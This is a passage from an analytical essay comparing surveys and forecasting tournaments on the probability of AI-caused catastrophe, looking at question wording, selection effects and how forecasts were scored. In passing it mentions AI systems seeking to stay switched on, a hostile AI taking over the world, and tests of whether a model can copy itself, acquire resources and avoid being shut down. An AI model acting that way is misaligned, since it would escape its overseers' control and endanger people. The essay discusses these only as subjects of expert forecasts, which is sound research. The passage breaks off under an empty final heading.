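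Bensinger published one comparison relevant to the two groups, covering the 19 technical safety and strategy researchers who named MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI or the Future of Humanity Institute as their employer. On the first question, 11 of the 19 gave more than 10%. Ten of those 11 were among the 15 who did technical safety research, which leaves one of the four who did only strategy work. The technical researchers look more worried, but four people are far too few to support a conclusion. If the two groups had identical views, chance alone would produce a count this low among the four about 18% of the time.

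Answers differed more clearly by employer. On the second question, the five respondents from MIRI gave a mean of 80%, while those from OpenAI averaged about 21%. The overall average therefore depends heavily on how many people from each organisation answered.

The answers also depend on how people read the questions. One respondent answered 50% to the second question but said this included futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, and that a narrower reading would lower the figure to about 15%. Several people gave a higher probability for the second question than for the first because they thought developers might ignore good safety research, a possibility that the first question arguably leaves out. Many also described their numbers as unstable.

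In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at the five organisations would give a probability above 10% to a claim close to his first question. The survey figure was 58%. He attributed the difference partly to changes in the field since 2017, but also said it cast some doubt on his original prediction. He had probably overestimated how worried these researchers were, even though he worked in the field and talked to them regularly.

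### A survey of many of the same organisations

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers and received 75 replies. They defined an existential catastrophe as one in which intelligent life from Earth dies out early or permanently loses most of its potential. A catastrophe counted as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Respondents' median probability for such a catastrophe was 10% and the mean was 23%. For the next 50 years alone, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%.

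The 2020 survey's median was a third of Bensinger's, although its broader definition should have made it higher. That definition covers deliberate misuse and wars made worse by AI, whereas Bensinger's second question covers only systems that don't do what their deployers wanted. The two surveys went to several of the same organisations less than a year apart.

The number of MIRI staff explains some of the difference. Among respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey. But the median on Bensinger's second question is still 26% without MIRI staff and people who named no employer.

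The answer format may also have affected the results. Bensinger asked for a number, while Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered a list that began at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case of this effect, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether the question gave examples of unlikely events. People who think about AI risk for a living are probably harder to sway. Bensinger also warned that respondents knew he put a high probability on catastrophe, and some may have adjusted their answers towards his.

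No one has worked out how much each of these factors contributed. But if two surveys of overlapping organisations can differ by a factor of three, a difference of that size between technical researchers in one survey and strategists in another could also come from how the surveys were run.

### Authors at machine-learning conferences

The AI Impacts surveys are the best source on technical researchers at large, most of whom don't work on safety. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Two of the questions covered catastrophes caused by "future AI advances", one with no deadline and one limited to the next 100 years, and the median answer to both was 5%. The third covered only catastrophes caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and its median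 answer was 10%.

These answers are odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe and so can't be the more likely event. But the two sets of answers differ less than their medians do. On the general version, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and on the loss-of-control version 51% did. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can double when the share of respondents giving at least 10% rises by a few percentage points.

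All respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16% on the general extinction question. Having to divide the total among five outcomes may have lowered the highest answers. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

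AI Impacts published the next round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the survey's methods and main results. In December 2024 the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. On the general extinction question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

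Technical researchers became slightly more worried between 2023 and 2024. The median doubled in little over a year, but again mostly because respondents tend to give round numbers. Across the three extinction questions, the share of answers of at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. The mean on the general question rose by only about two points. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

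Journalists reported the 2023 result as a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, and Scientific American soon published a critical article, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The news headlines exaggerated in one respect, because the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Critics can also note that the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, support work on AI risk. Grace and colleagues released the full questions and anonymised answers, so anyone can check the wording and repeat the analysis.

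Another doubt is whether the extinction figure came from a small subset of respondents, since only 149 people answered the general version of the question in 2022. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which answers questions about its methods, says that everyone who completed the survey was asked about extinction-like outcomes in two ways, and that four different wordings gave similar answers. This is a good reply to the claim that one badly worded question produced the result, but it doesn't address the possibility that worried researchers were more likely to take part.

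### Attendees at a summit on existential risk

Surveys of people who work on existential risk are much smaller. In February 2026 the organisers of the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. Many were presumably strategists, but the results aren't split by type of work.

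The summit question doesn't mention AI, so it also covers nuclear war and pandemics. Attendees also disagreed about "disempowerment". One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. On that reading, part of the 25% may cover outcomes that aren't catastrophes.

The table shows what each survey asked about. Only the AI Impacts and summit questions describe the outcome in nearly the same way, but they specify different causes and deadlines.

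| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2020 | Safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe that better handling of AI could have avoided | None | 10% |
| Same survey | Same people | Same event | 50 years | 5% |
| Bensinger, 2021, first question | People working on long-term AI risk | Drastic loss of future value from too little technical safety research | None | 20% |
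| Same survey, second question | Same people | Drastic loss of future value from AI not doing what deployers wanted | None | 30% |
| AI Impacts, answers from 2024 | Machine-learning authors | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment caused by AI | None | 10% |
| Summit, 2026 | Attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

In the 2020 survey, limiting the question to 50 years halved the median, so the summit figure would probably be higher than 25% without a deadline. It would be lower if the question had covered only AI. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so the 15-point gap between summit attendees and machine-learning authors is only a rough guide to how far their views differ.

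The surveys suggest that people who work on AI risk usually give higher probabilities of catastrophe than people who work on AI in general. They don't show that strategists give higher probabilities than technical researchers. Most of the worried researchers in Bensinger's comparison did technical work. The 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers found the same median probability as the 2024 survey of machine-learning authors, though AI progressed rapidly in the four years between them.

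### How wording moves the dates

Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI will match people. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about timing in two ways. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half were given fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability for each. The table shows how many years respondents expected it would take for the probability to reach 50%, along with an estimate based on their experience of their own fields.

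| What the survey asked | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, with fixed probabilities | 17 |
| High-level machine intelligence, with fixed periods | 34 |
| High-level machine intelligence, both forms combined | 24 |
| Full automation of labour, both forms combined | 93 |
| Share of the way to human-level performance covered so far in the respondent's own field, projected forward | 19 |

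The first two rows concern the same event, and respondents were randomly assigned to them, so the form of the question must have caused most of the 17-year difference. Asking about fixed periods also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. A respondent who sees "10 years, 20 years, 50 years" may take the list as a hint about which answers are sensible.

The difference between 24 and 93 years is harder to explain, because the two questions differed in several ways. Before giving a date for full automation of labour, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go, which could easily have made their dates later. Only the machine-intelligence question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The gap remained in the 2024 answers, for which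 Portfolio gives dates of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation of labour.

This makes any single year a misleading summary of researchers' views. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers to both questions and reporting a range, which for the 2023 survey gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is closer to what the respondents said than the single year 2047.

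Summit attendees gave earlier dates, with a median of 2033 for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence. Their definition was easier to meet, since it required AI to be able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy rather than all of them. Several said that physical jobs had pushed their answers later. Their answers also came 14 months after the December 2024 ones. The attendees probably expect faster progress than machine-learning authors, but the nine-year gap between 2033 and 2042 overstates the difference in their expectations.

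Some researchers say artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists under weaker definitions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that such a system already existed, while 52% thought that building one would take a fundamental breakthrough.

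### Who is invited, who answers and who enters the field

A selection effect arises when people join a group, or answer a survey, partly because they hold the belief the survey measures. The selection can begin with the invitations. One critic of the summit survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, given them memos by prominent proponents of those ideas, and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the cluster accounted for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

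The organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who take it seriously, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied, because many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Another reader listed groups that he thought fell outside the cluster, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. More attendees from MIRI or the pause campaign would probably have raised the median, and more academics would probably have lowered it. So the sample is clearly unrepresentative, but it isn't clear that 25% overestimates what people in the wider field believe.

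Surveys of technical researchers also depend on who is invited. AI Impacts invites people who have published at certain venues, and the companies that train the largest models now publish less there. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think this probably left researchers at these companies underrepresented. The survey may therefore miss many of the people with early access to new results.

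Even if a survey invites a representative group of researchers, its sample can be distorted if worried people are more willing to answer. Suppose that 40% of the researchers invited would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If 20% of them respond, but only 12% of everyone else does, the overall response rate is about 15%, the same as in the 2023 survey. About 53% of respondents would then put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 40% of everyone invited.

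Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying participants and saying little about the survey's content in the invitation. They found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, which suggests that activists hadn't flooded the survey. These checks make a large distortion less likely, but they can't rule out a moderate one, because nobody knows what the 85% who didn't respond would have said.

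Some survey respondents decline to give a number. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the chance between 60% and 80%, while others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak. Another group said too little was known to make an estimate. Averaging the numbers would leave out that group's view of the risk.

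People with little interest in AI risk have no reason to attend an event about it, so the audience at such an event is an especially clear case of selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted the general extinction question from AI Impacts. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI authors surveyed in 2023. Selection doesn't account for all of the difference, because the Harvard question added the word "unimpeded", offered bands instead of a blank space, and was asked more than two years later.

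The most important selection may happen years before a survey, when people choose careers. People who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, or who don't expect human-level AI until 2150, have little reason to spend a decade working on AI risk now. Surveys of strategists and safety researchers therefore tend to find high risk and early dates even when everyone invited replies. People who study harms from present-day systems often call themselves AI ethicists and may never appear on a list of safety experts. Technical researchers also select themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI experts may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could make their dates too early. It could also make their estimates of danger too low, if people who are optimistic about what AI can do are also optimistic about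 its effects.

### Does learning about AI safety make people more worried?

The high estimates of people who study AI risk might show that the arguments are good if studying them made people more concerned, but would be little evidence about the risk itself if concern only led people to study it. In a survey published in 2025, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety concepts and their reactions to arguments about risk. Most (78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with these kinds of concepts.

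Field took this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better, which assumes that learning them changes people's minds. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in their much larger sample, where respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Seniority made little difference, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from experience with AI in general.

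But both results would also appear if worried people read more about what worries them. Someone who thinks AI is a controllable tool has no particular reason to look up instrumental convergence. Expecting very capable AI soon may also lead researchers both to worry more and to read more.

Changes over time are a rough test of whether exposure to the arguments raises concern. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, ChatGPT appeared, prominent scientists signed two public letters about AI dangers, and governments began to discuss regulation, so most researchers must have heard more about the risks. Yet the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. This counts against a strong effect, though hearing about a public letter is very different from studying the arguments in detail, and concern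 rose slightly the following year.

People in the field also lower some of their risk estimates. In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said that since their first year in AI safety or governance they had lowered their estimate for one well-known scenario, in which a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to take over the world. Some of them may just have come to think that other disasters would happen first, but the result suggests that they had revised at least some of the beliefs they arrived with.

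The evidence fits the idea that concerned researchers are more likely to learn the arguments at least as well as the idea that learning the arguments makes researchers concerned, and both probably happen. A better test would be to pick researchers at random, give some of them the arguments to study, and ask all of them for a probability before and afterwards. Surveying people who chose to attend an event isn't enough, even if they are surveyed before and after, because it can't show how people who didn't attend would react. Even if the arguments turned out to be persuasive, that wouldn't prove them correct, since bad arguments can also persuade people.

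### Why agreement does not show accuracy

Surveys can show what a group believes, but not whether it's right. Answers about catastrophe vary so widely that many respondents must be far from the best estimate, whatever it is. Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of researchers in the December 2024 survey put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He argues that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but here there isn't one.

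Some answers are also hard to reconcile. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks this makes no sense, because high-level machine intelligence is already better than people at every task. A 10% chance does seem low for systems that by definition could also do AI research better than people, though it isn't strictly a contradiction, since a machine can be better without being vastly better. The low figure suggests that many respondents hadn't worked through what the definition implied.

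Averaging many answers can cancel out individual mistakes, as Grace and colleagues point out. This works only if the mistakes go in different directions. If most technical researchers underestimate the danger because they have barely thought about it, or most strategists overestimate it because they entered the field already worried, a larger sample will give a more precise average but won't remove the shared error.

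## The 2022 tournament and the debate that followed it

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gave people months to think about their forecasts, put them in teams with others who disagreed, and offered prizes for accuracy and persuasion. Survey respondents, by contrast, usually answer alone in a few minutes and are never scored. Ezra Karger, an economist, and Philip Tetlock had proposed the tournament a year earlier, after failing to find a systematic survey of what experts thought about long-run dangers to humanity. At the time, people usually quoted the personal estimates of one philosopher, Toby Ord, from his book *The Precipice*.

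### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the institute, swaps the last two numbers. But her table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there can't have been only 80.

Karger explains the procedure in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts independently. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams and asked everyone to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, they merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. In the last stage, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

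Every participant had to give probabilities for catastrophe and extinction, from AI and from other causes, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. Participants explained their numbers in writing, producing more than five million words. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000.

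Forecasts for dates up to 2030 can be checked against outcomes. For later dates, the organisers scored participants on how well they predicted each other's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring, and they also gave prizes for persuasive explanations. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers whether the incentives pushed estimates down, since nobody can collect a prize after humanity dies out. He thinks they didn't, because most of the money rewarded other things and lowering an already low probability would gain a forecaster almost nothing. Participants also gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of everyone else's, so they had no obvious financial reason to hide an unusual view.

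### Who counted as an expert

Only about 30 of the 80 experts specialized in AI. The others worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Two analysts independently classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled their disagreements.

The organisers found some experts through an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its money and attention into existential risk. They found others by approaching organisations that work on such risks. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So people who already thought the risks were large were probably more likely to sign up. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its experts were not a representative sample of their fields.

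It's hard to tell how much this raised the AI experts' estimates. Their median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 is below the 5% that machine-learning authors gave in the 2023 AI Impacts survey for the next 100 years. The survey's question was broader, but the comparison gives no sign that the tournament's AI experts were much more alarmed than technical researchers in general.

It is also unclear whether the AI experts were technical researchers. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote afterwards that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning". He thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. If his impression was right, many of the AI experts were closer to strategists. Outsiders can't check his impression because the organisers keep participants'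 employers and roles confidential.

The group in the tournament closest to strategists was a separate group of 15 specialists in existential risk generally. Their median was 4.75%, compared with 3% for the AI experts. This is only weak evidence that strategists were more worried, because the samples were small and some of the AI experts may have been strategists too.

### What each group predicted

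The medians for AI come from 88 superforecasters and from 29 or 30 AI experts, depending on the question.

| Event caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

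Experts from every field put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. Superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%. In the podcast interview, Karger at one point gives 6% and 1% as the figures for extinction from AI, but those figures are for extinction from all causes.

Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as an asteroid impact, at about 0.004%, so the experts didn't give higher numbers for everything. Scientists have good evidence of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so forecasters could start from the same historical rate, but they had nothing similar for AI. Across the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. As with Tetlock's forecasts of nuclear war, a person's general outlook seems to have affected the answers.

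Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed more about how dangerous AI would be than about when it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts estimated the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2070, meaning roughly that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. The median was 13% for superforecasters and 20% for AI experts. They also estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if such systems arrived by 2070, with medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. Multiplying each group's two medians gives 0.13% for superforecasters and 1.2% for AI experts, a ninefold gap. Differences over timing contribute a factor of about 1.5, and differences over danger a factor of 6. The calculation is rough because it multiplies medians and leaves out AI that arrives after 2070.

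Some of the experts' other forecasts came from very few people. According to Karger, one of the sharpest disagreements was over the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. AI experts put it at 25% and superforecasters at less than 3%, but Hadshar's table of forecasts about AI timelines shows that the 25% comes from five AI experts. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in the later survey, their median was 5%, compared with 3% for superforecasters. The group's forecasts of when artificial general intelligence would exist also came from five AI experts.

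The two groups disagreed much less about what to do. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both gave the largest share to AI. A superforecaster could think AI was unlikely to cause extinction and still think too few people were working to prevent it.

### Why four months of discussion changed few minds

The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce an agreed estimate. But *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs", even though participants could earn money by persuading others. The most active participants also changed their forecasts little. This result covers only the long-run questions, because too few people gave both early and late forecasts on the short-run ones.

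Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where they would never be shown to be wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

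The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Someone who sincerely expects the danger to begin when machines surpass people would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. That expectation has a harder time explaining why the most worried participants overestimated other people's worry. The overestimate suggests they had misjudged how persuasive their case was, though it doesn't show the case was wrong.

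Participants gave more ordinary reasons. Teams talked mainly through written comments, under usernames, and one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. By then he had forgotten his own reasoning and had to rely on his notes. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions, 59 in all. He thought most of the time should have gone to a few, namely when AI would become dangerous if its goals conflicted with people's, and how suddenly it would go from human level to far beyond. He also found that many superforecasters regarded recent AI progress as hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

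Experts also dropped out at a higher rate than superforecasters (51% versus 19%), so fewer experts were there to make their case in the later stages. One reader of the results suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, because academics, unlike superforecasters, don't normally spend months in a forecasting contest. That might have raised the experts' estimates, but nobody measured participants' personalities.

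### Complaints about the participants

Several participants complained about careless answers. One said that people had given an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically inconsistent, and that someone had put the number of future humans below 100. Another believed the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster when he wasn't one. Others had better experiences, and one said that most of the good discussion came in the later stages.

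A few absurd answers would hardly change a median of 88 forecasts, which is one reason to report medians rather than means. Widespread lack of effort would be more serious, so Alexander checked for it on questions where good data existed. Both groups gave similar, sensible answers about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They diverged on events without precedent. This is evidence that most participants were competent, but it doesn't show that they understood AI. Alexander doubted that a couple of months of discussion, shared with many other questions, was enough for people new to the subject.

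The background material may also have influenced the estimates. It listed seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. One critic suspected that the experts had stayed close to this figure. A participant who had put extinction from AI at 22% thought the material had instead held estimates down, because people treated Ord's estimate of 10% as the extreme view and didn't want to exceed it.

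The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its estimates could have gone out of date quickly. The organisers contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and most had not changed their minds. Alexander thought this made sense, because most participants already expected human-level AI within the century and disagreed mainly about its consequences. After considering this, he lowered his own estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 33% to 20–25%, still far above either group's estimate.

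### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the institute had scored 38 questions, including four on AI performance. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages of text. For these two and for MATH, the table gives the probability each group assigned to the performance AI systems actually achieved. The Brier scores treat each result as an event that happened.

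| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The forecasters Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned also underestimated it. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had thought this very unlikely, but they gave it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Their advantage on this question looks small under the Brier score but is clearer under the log score, where they scored 2.45 and the superforecasters 3.77 (lower is better).

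The experts beat the superforecasters on all four AI tests, but this is weaker evidence than four independent wins would be. Language models improved quickly, and better models score higher on all four tests, so anyone who expected faster progress would have beaten the superforecasters on each one. The experts' figures may also come from few people, since participants answered only some of the shorter-range questions and just nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI.

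The original analysis found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts of the three benchmark scores for 2030. The experts still did better in the 2025 scoring, which is possible because two groups can agree on the most likely score while one gives a much higher probability to an unusually large jump.

Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The public's much lower score counts against the idea that most participants put in little effort.

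Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the existing trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

### How the experts could win on AI and tie overall

The four AI questions have little effect on an average over 38 questions. The experts' average Brier score on those four is 0.58, and the superforecasters' is 0.82. If plain Brier scores had decided the overall ranking, the superforecasters could have made up the difference by averaging 0.03 better on the other 34 questions. This calculation is only an illustration, because the institute standardised its scores and some questions asked for quantities rather than probabilities.

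Superforecasters were closer than experts on climate technology, though. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

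In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't. Or specialists may tend to be optimistic about the technology they study, and AI happened to be the one where optimism was right. Four related results aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

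The success of the trend rule is also compatible with the surprises in AI. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Projecting the past forward works well on such questions, so the rule can do best on average even if it misses a sudden jump. Its success can't provide much reassurance about catastrophe, because a catastrophe would be a break with the past, which the rule never predicts.

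The institute divided participants into four groups by the accuracy of their short-run forecasts and found that the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. So participants' accuracy up to 2025 gives no reason to favour the low estimates of AI risk over the high ones, or the reverse.

Forecasting skill may still matter for judging long-run risk, even though the correlation was near zero. The accuracy measure covered hydrogen prices and bioweapons as well as AI, and luck strongly affected the scores. Suppose only a tenth of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill. A true correlation of 0.4 between skill and risk estimates would then appear as about 0.13, too small to be statistically significant even with all 169 participants.

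Many of the short-run questions were also poor tests of the long-run disagreement. The organisers say in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future while disagreeing strongly about existential risk. If two people make the same forecast for 2030, the outcome can't show which of them is right about 2100.

AI experts and superforecasters did disagree on one question due in 2030, which asks whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he affirms it, but the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.1 to 1, if he doesn't.

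### Twenty-two people look for cruxes

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a smaller group to find out why people disagreed so much. It called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to identify what divides them. It published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had 11 domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism. The published results don't separate technical researchers from strategists in either group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

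Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". In such a collapse, for at least a million years, either the population would stay below one million or annual world output would stay below $1 trillion. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. These small changes didn't come entirely from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

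The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They concentrated on those that would be answered by 2030. For each one, a participant estimated how likely the event in question was, and how likely an AI catastrophe would be with and without that event.

The institute gives an example of a participant who starts with a 25% probability of catastrophe and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her probability drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by likelihood, is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, which matches her starting point, as it must if her beliefs are consistent. So she can expect learning the outcome to make her forecast more accurate, but not to raise or lower it on average.

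By her own estimates, her expected log score is 0.562 before she learns the answer to the crux and 0.533 afterwards. An infallible oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would reduce it to zero. The crux is therefore worth about 5% as much as the oracle ((0.562 − 0.533) / 0.562). At least half the participants in each group found a question worth at least 5–10% as much.

A second measure estimated how much the answer would narrow the gap between the two sides. The best crux by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would reduce the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance.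 If it happened, their probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, closing less than one point of the gap. If it didn't, the concerned group would worry less, because AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities.

No single crux could have done much better, because the sceptics' initial forecasts were so low. If a forecaster puts the risk at 0.12% and would raise his estimate to 20% after some event, then to be consistent he must give that event a chance of at most 0.6%, because 0.6% × 20% is 0.12%. Any event that would persuade a sceptic of the concerned view must therefore be one he considers very unlikely. People who disagree by a factor of more than 100 can't both expect the same question to settle the matter.

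The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers would learn to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would also have changed their estimates a lot after a war between major powers, perhaps because it would speed up investment in AI. The sceptics' best cruxes were about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Both groups thought it would be informative if people whose judgement they trusted changed their minds.

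Progress on most AI capabilities was not a strong crux for either side, which helps explain why the benchmark results scored in 2025 do little to settle the argument about 2100. A sceptic could be wrong about when AI would win an Olympiad gold medal and still have no reason, on his own view, to expect human extinction.

### What the remaining disagreement was about

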